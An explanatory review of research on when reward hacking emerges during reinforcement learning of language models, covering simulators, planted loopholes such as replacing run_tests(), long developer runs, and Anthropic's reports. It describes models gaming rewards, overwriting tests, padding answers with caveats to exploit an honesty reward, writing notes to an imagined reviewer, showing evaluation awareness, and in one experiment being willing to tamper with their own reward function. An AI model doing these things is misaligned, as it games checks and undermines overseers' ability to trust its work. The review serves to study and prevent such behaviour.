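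Under this update, the share of hacks also depends on how much training favors correct answers. Suppose a problem starts with 1% hacks, 20% correct answers and 79% other responses. If training raises Δ for hacks to 3 and leaves Δ for correct answers at 0, hacks rise to about 17% of rollouts. If Δ for correct answers also rises to 3, hacks reach only 4%, because correct answers now make up 80%.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset for the eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model would take.

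SimHack's error was less than half that of predictions from five real runs, but this comparison favours the simulator. When ten runs are split into two groups of five, a high median in one group tends to go with a low median in the other, which exaggerates the error of using one group to predict the other. Even predicting with the median of all ten runs would have given an error of roughly 12%, about half the 23.5% error of the five-run predictions. SimHack therefore did about as well as the variation between runs allowed.

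The researchers also used SimHack to choose four new problem orderings, then tested them in real runs. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, one random and the others sorted by difficulty or initial hacking rate. The share of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, although later onset gave the policy more time to learn honestly. All eight orderings used the same kinds of problem and the same loophole, so the number of training steps alone can't explain the difference.

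### How much the initial frequency tells

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Jessica Li for the reinforcement learning tools company Prime Intellect, reports a closer link between initial frequency and onset. Li trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 steps to write a story about an ancient forest. In each run, the reward secretly favoured a particular word, and she recorded when half of the responses contained it.

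The table adds two calculations to her results. One is the number of responses per step expected to contain the word at the start, with a batch size of 128. The other is how long the word would take to reach 50% if its odds rose by 25% at every step.

| Word | Share before training | Expected per step at the start | Steps to 50%, actual | Steps to 50% at constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 | 29 |
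| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 26 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 24 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 19 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 |

Constant growth fits the two common words well, but the three rare ones took much longer than it predicts. This supports Li's explanation that training has to find a rare hack before it can amplify it. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear in no responses in about 82% of steps, and those steps could not reinforce it. Even so, the word had reached 47.7% by step 100. Li concludes that a hack can still emerge from any non-zero starting probability, though slowly.

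Her evidence for that conclusion is weak for the three rarest words. Their percentages match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 responses, so a few different samples could have changed their order. The experiment also covers only words that the untrained model produced, so it can't show what happens to a hack that is a thousand times rarer.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Li kept the starting model and the task the same and changed only the word. Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies, which could also differ in how well they can do the task honestly. Initial frequency may predict onset when everything else is equal, but not when that ability also differs.

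*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes measuring the expected number of rewarded responses of each kind per step, which also takes the checker into account. A trick that makes up 4% of responses but passes the checker only 5% of the time would receive about 0.5 rewards per 256 rollouts. One that makes up 0.3% of responses but always passes would receive about 0.8, so the rarer trick would be reinforced more.

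A hack can also spread by appearing alongside good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with scores from a language-model judge, plus a bonus for a planted feature such as self-praise or a specific word. They defined hacking as a gap between the two scores together with frequent use of the planted feature. By that definition, hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of task and feature they ran, between steps 68 and 478.

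In the first 60 steps, the features that spread early were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was less common in good answers, where its odds were 0.53 to 0.57 times those in bad answers, and hacking through self-praise began after step 450 on both tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that honest training reinforces a feature when it tends to appear in good answers. However, the evidence comes from only six runs, and the earliest hacking began just eight steps after the measurement period ended, so the feature involved may already have begun to spread during that period.

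### When the task reward has nothing left to teach

Li also varied the difficulty of a different writing task while keeping the hidden reward for the word "silver". Hacking took over fastest when the task was impossible and slowest when the policy could still improve at it.

| Task reward during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| Stuck near 0, because the policy had to meet every requirement | 38 |
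| Full from the start, with only the easiest requirement | 47 |
| Full from the start, with any one requirement enough | 51 |
| Rose from 0.67 to 0.95, averaged over all requirements | 58 |
| Rose from 0.72 to 0.90, averaged over seven requirements | 77 |

Each figure appears to come from one run, so small differences, such as 47 versus 51, may be due to chance. The difference between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

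In the earlier 16-rollout example, a hack got no advantage on a solved problem. Li's results differ because the hidden word earns an extra reward even when the response meets every requirement.

Suppose this extra reward makes up 10% of the total and the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 responses all get full task reward and only one contains the word, that response gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26, a difference of about 4.1. If the task rewards instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word adds only about 0.55 to a response's advantage. When task reward plateaus at its maximum, a minor part of the score, such as a bonus for style or length, can therefore determine which responses are reinforced.

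Closing a loophole can make reward hacking stronger. This happened when Li banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The ban made the task harder, so the policy had less to gain from doing it properly, while the hidden reward stayed the same size.

### Doubling the length of training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested more directly whether extra training causes hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same kind of run_tests() loophole. Each run lasted 400 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems per step, and each experiment used ten random seeds.

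One study compared training sets of 992 problems. The untrained policy solved 20% of the hard set on average and 49% of the easy set. Hacking took over in all ten runs on the hard set, but in only six of ten on the easy set. The study counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct responses or the policy's answers broke down. Deng and colleagues used a different threshold.

If difficulty made no difference, a gap of ten runs to six would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. The difference in timing is stronger evidence. Across the experiments, hacking began about 70 steps later on average with the easy set, which would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001).

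Wong and colleagues then continued the easy-set runs to 800 steps to check whether the policies that had not learned to hack would do so with more training. Each seed's hacking rate on test problems stayed nearly the same, and the non-hacking policies' scores on the real task barely changed between steps 400 and 800. These policies therefore seem to have spent 400 steps near a plateau in true reward without starting to hack, even though the loophole was still available.

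This is the best evidence so far that neither elapsed time nor a plateau is enough to cause hacking, but it comes from only about four honest runs, measured at two points. It would also be weaker evidence if the learning rate had already fallen close to zero by step 400, because the policy could then hardly have changed. Wong and colleagues did not extend the runs on harder problems.

### Unsolved problems or elapsed steps

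The comparison between easy and hard sets fits the idea that hacking depends on the supply of unsolved problems, where only a hack earns reward. But the easy set still left many chances to hack. Even if the untrained policy always solved 49% of the easy problems and never solved the rest, about 500 of the 992 would have been unsolved at the start. Over 800 steps, the policy would have seen each problem about 13 times.

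The number of unsolved problems also can't explain why their order matters, or why Wu and Tang could make hacking start earlier just by limiting how many correct rollouts contributed to each update. The balance between rewarded hacks and rewarded honest solutions therefore seems to matter more than the number of unsolved problems.

This balance may also explain why some of the easy-set runs hacked while others did not. On a partly solved problem, the more common of the two rewarded behaviours can displace the other. Small random differences early in training could then determine which behaviour takes over. The result could persist, because if the policy stops writing hacks altogether, further training has none to reinforce. Wong and colleagues' results fit this account, but they did not test it directly.

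More steps still give the policy more chances to find a rare hack. If each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of being a successful hack, an 800-step run with 256 rollouts per step has an 18% chance of producing at least one. A run as long as the 100,000 GPU-hour ScaleRL run, with about 15 million rollouts, would produce about 15. Two of the onsets of hacking in Wang and colleagues' experiments came after step 400, so runs that stopped there would have looked safe.

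### Planted loopholes in small models

These experiments can show what affects the spread of a hack that a small model can already find, but they reveal less about how a model discovers a new one. Deng et al., Wong et al., and Wu et al. all used LeetCode problems where the policy could replace the test. In most of these runs, the prompt named the test function and the same trick worked on every problem, so the hack was easy to find and transfer.

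Hacking may spread less readily when each problem has a different flaw. EleutherAI suspects that its Qwen3 models were slow to learn hacking because they don't readily generalise it from one coding problem to another. But when Wu and Tang gave Qwen3 models a single loophole that worked on every problem, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions hacked 79% and 75% of test problems. The model family also matters, since EleutherAI found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised hacking more readily than Qwen3 after supervised training.

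The Qwen3 policies in the experiments by Deng and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues also answered without writing out their reasoning first. A larger model that can reason at length might work out how a checker operates and find a loophole that it would almost never find by chance. SimHack can't predict this because it only tracks kinds of behaviour that the researchers have already defined and can detect.

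## Long runs reported by model developers

Model developers train larger models than the ones in those experiments, on tasks whose flaws are unintentional, but they publish less about these runs. Few of their reports show a full reward curve alongside a separate measure of behaviour, so it is often hard to tell whether behaviour changed before, during or after a plateau.

### Tripling the length of a run

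The best-documented long run comes from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), which publishes the data, code and weights of its Olmo models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that Ai2 first released after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 then continued the run to step 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

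Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3*, reports that the extension took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is more than the entire longest ScaleRL run used, for about a fifth as many steps. Olmo is four times the size of the ScaleRL model, and its responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

The training set had about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general chat. Programs scored the responses to the first three kinds, and another language model scored the chat responses. Training used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. Saturated prompts were replaced during training, so benchmark scores are a better guide to progress than the average training reward.

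| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 750 | Step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
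| GPQA (science) | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Combined safety score | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The AIME 2024 score gained only 0.8 points in the first 750 steps. Ai2 repeated its evaluations to measure their noise and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on this benchmark, so the gain is hard to distinguish from zero. A developer who judged the run by AIME 2024 could have stopped there and missed the next 3.8 points. Scores on AIME 2025 and ZebraLogic also improved faster per step in the extension than before it. However, the scores come from three points in training, so they don't show whether the curves between them were smooth.

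Ai2 stopped at step 2,300 because of limited compute and reports that performance had not fully saturated. The extension is therefore good evidence that a long run can keep improving performance, but it doesn't show what happens after a plateau.

Programming comes closest to a plateau. The training set included about 23,000 programming prompts, yet the LiveCodeBench score was almost the same after 1,550 more steps, and two other programming benchmarks rose by 0.3 points or less. The announcement mentions stronger coding performance, but these scores barely support that. The policy changed a great deal on other tasks over the same steps, so a flat score in one domain is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

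### Changes outside the target

AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. The model's score fell 4.4 points in the first 750 steps and another 5.1 in the extension, back to 69.1, its score after the first stage of fine-tuning. The second drop is about three times what evaluation noise would typically produce.

Ai2 had seen a similar trade-off in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on instruction-following alone raised the IFEval score and lowered the AlpacaEval score, while training on the full mixture kept both high. *Olmo 3* credits the chat judge in the mixture with keeping responses well formed. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the AlpacaEval score fell even with the mixture.

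The AlpacaEval score could have fallen for at least two reasons. The other domains may have crowded out chat, or the policy may have learned to write responses that score well with the training judge but not with AlpacaEval's judge. The chat reward from the extension could help distinguish these explanations. If it rose while AlpacaEval fell, the policy was probably over-optimising for the training judge. If it fell too, crowding out would be more likely.

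The safety score changed even more, but in the other direction, rising by 14.8 points in the extension although the training set has no separate safety domain. The report's main discussion of the extension says that most other benchmarks stayed about the same, names only AlpacaEval as an exception, and does not explain the safety gain. This side effect of longer training looks beneficial, but no one could have predicted it from the verifiable rewards.

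A benchmark score can fall even when training reward in the same subject rises. During the smaller Olmo model's final run, rewards for mathematics, programming and instruction-following all increased steadily. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics benchmark fell from 74.6 to 71.6, although its AIME 2025 score rose from 62.7 to 64.6.

Ai2 also found that training on a single domain produced higher training reward in that domain than training on the mixture, but not better benchmark results. Ai2 suggests that mixing domains may prevent some reward hacking. A simpler explanation is that, at any given step, the mixed run has trained on fewer problems from each domain.

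Ai2 released the models from steps 750 and 2,300, so other researchers could check the models' answers for tricks or compare their Pass@N to see whether the late gains in mathematics came with lower coverage.

### Scores that rise while the weights settle

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM (2026) tracked changes in the weights as well as the scores of models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, most of the models went through mid-training, an extra stage of training on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text.

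Many benchmark scores were still rising, steadily or with fluctuations, after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, kept improving at programming, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small kept improving at both programming and mathematics. Runwal and colleagues conclude that further gains were still available. Their main comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run, which makes the final scores look somewhat better than a fixed stopping point would.

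They followed the weights of two 8-billion-parameter models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, from step 20 to step 960. They measured how far the weights had moved as

δ = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

where W_old is the set of weights before reinforcement learning, W_new is the set at a later step, and the bars denote the length of the vector. For Granite, δ ended at about 0.0003, or 0.03% of the weights' own length. Mid-training had moved them about 580 times as far.

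Most of that movement happened in the first 200 to 400 steps. In Nemotron-H's attention layers, δ had reached 80% of its final value by step 400. If all updates had been the same size, the figure would have been 42% if they all went in the same direction and about 65% if their directions were random. Later updates must therefore have been smaller or have partly undone earlier ones.

Unlike δ, the share of individual weights that had changed by more than 1% kept growing in the same runs, from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960. The two measures can differ because δ depends mostly on the largest changes, and a weight close to zero can change by well over 1% while adding almost nothing to δ. A developer who looked only at δ would think training had nearly finished, although more weights were still changing and many scores were still rising.

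Internal similarity is an even less sensitive measure. Runwal and colleagues compared models' internal activations before and after reinforcement learning, using a score where 1 means identical geometry. The score stayed above 0.998 for all three models they tested, even though Llama-3.1 solved held-out mathematics problems in 43.1% of attempts before training and 64.6% after. Since the score barely changed despite this gain, it would probably also fail to reveal a policy that had started reward hacking.

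### Flat at zero

Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to four models without mid-training them first. In three of them, AIME scores stayed near zero. Scores on easier mathematics and programming rose, and in two of the models GPQA-Diamond scores fell below their starting values. This is a clear case of training changing a model while a benchmark curve stayed flat, although the curve was flat at the bottom of the scale.

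The choice of training problems may have contributed. Runwal and colleagues kept mathematics problems that the mid-trained Granite model had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A model without mid-training would probably fail most of these on every attempt, and a reward stuck near its minimum for that reason could be mistaken for a limit of the model.

In the two models tracked in detail, the weights moved about as far without mid-training as with it. This doesn't prove that the gradients were equally useful in both cases, because with an optimiser such as AdamW, weak or noisy gradients can move the weights nearly as far as strong ones.

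In another run, Granite gradually learned to solve programming prompts that it had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. Runwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model could solve a wider range of problems after training. However, 16 failures in a row don't rule out a pass rate of several percent, so the model may already have been able to solve some of these prompts. The prompts were also part of the training set, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

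### Muse Spark

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that during reinforcement learning of its model Muse Spark, Pass@1 and Pass@16 on the training data grew log-linearly with the number of steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose smoothly. As Meta describes them, none of these curves had reached a plateau.

A log-linear curve can look like a plateau when training steps are plotted on a linear axis. While the log-linear trend holds, the policy gains only as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as it did between steps 100 and 200. A developer who stopped when the gain per 100 steps became small would have stopped because of cost, not because the policy could no longer improve.

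Meta measured compute in steps, which complicates comparison with the GPU-hour curves. Each step takes more compute when responses are longer, and Muse Spark's responses both lengthened and shortened during training.

The reward penalized long reasoning. On some benchmarks, including AIME, the policy first improved by reasoning for longer. It then shortened its reasoning sharply, which Meta calls thought compression, and later lengthened it again as its performance improved further. An accuracy curve alone would not have shown these two reversals in reasoning length.

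Meta attributes the compression to the length penalty, which could act through the group-relative advantage. When every rollout on a problem is correct, the shorter ones still get a higher reward, so training keeps favoring brevity on problems the policy has already solved. As more problems reach that state, the pressure for brevity would grow. It is less clear why the policy later began to write more again, but it may have had to reason for longer to solve the harder problems that remained.

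In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, every version with a length penalty eventually collapsed, whereas Meta describes a recovery. A well-chosen penalty might prevent the collapse, or a larger model might be less prone to it, but Meta's account doesn't provide a way to test either idea.

Meta also takes the rise in Pass@16 as a sign that training had not reduced the diversity of the policy's reasoning. This is weak evidence, because Pass@16 also rises when the policy only uses one existing method more often. The coverage losses in smaller models appeared at hundreds or thousands of attempts. To check for such losses, Meta would have to sample far more than 16 responses and use problems from outside the training set.

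According to *Life After Llama*, a news article about the release, Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. Without these details, other researchers can't reproduce the curves or compare the model's training with ScaleRL's.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-launch checkpoint of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness, or recognising that a scenario is a test, it had observed in any model. Meta's follow-up found initial evidence that this awareness may affect behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests. Because the evidence on Muse Spark's behaviour comes from a single checkpoint, it can't show whether reinforcement learning raised the rate or whether the rate rose while a reward curve was flat.

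### Loopholes that outpaced repairs

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the prompt mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

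Anthropic traces the notes to training tasks in which the prompt did mention a reviewer, which shows that a habit can spread beyond the tasks where it was learned. The disclaimers resemble the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment. In both cases the policy learned to add something that increased its reward, and added more of it than the task needed.

Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the tasks from which the model had learned it. The change in behaviour occurred during large-scale training, but Anthropic gives neither the length of the run nor a reward curve, so it is unclear whether the reward had levelled off. The timing is also unclear for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic detected its tendency to hack only late in training, but the tendency may have appeared earlier.

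By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments (tasks together with the software that presents and scores them) faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but people had to review each flag, and hacks and faulty set-ups accumulated faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Even after this, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

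Controlled experiments usually keep the same problems and loophole throughout a run, but a developer who keeps adding environments also keeps adding loopholes. A long period without exploits on the old tasks is therefore weaker evidence that the model won't exploit the new ones.

According to Anthropic, two kinds of faulty environment cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour, those that a model can cheat and those that it can't solve without cheating. Suppose that a tenth of the tasks in a run are of the second kind and the model learns to solve all the others. Without cheating, the average reward would level off at 0.9 out of 1. Any rise after that plateau would have to come from cheating, but the developer might mistake it for progress.

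To study the effect of hackable environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real ones that models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score highly. In simulations, it was willing to take harmful actions to succeed at a task, including tampering with its own reward function. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

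The before-and-after comparison makes it likely that this training caused the change, and the public models suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it. A cleaner control would be to train the same starting model for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments. The result is more about what the model was trained on than how long it was trained, and Anthropic doesn't link the change to a plateau.

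Anthropic later wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that its audits before release had not revealed signs of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has also found evidence that training aimed at alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking. It is still uncertain whether such improvements last through a long run. In a separate experiment, Claude developed methods for correcting alignment failures, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
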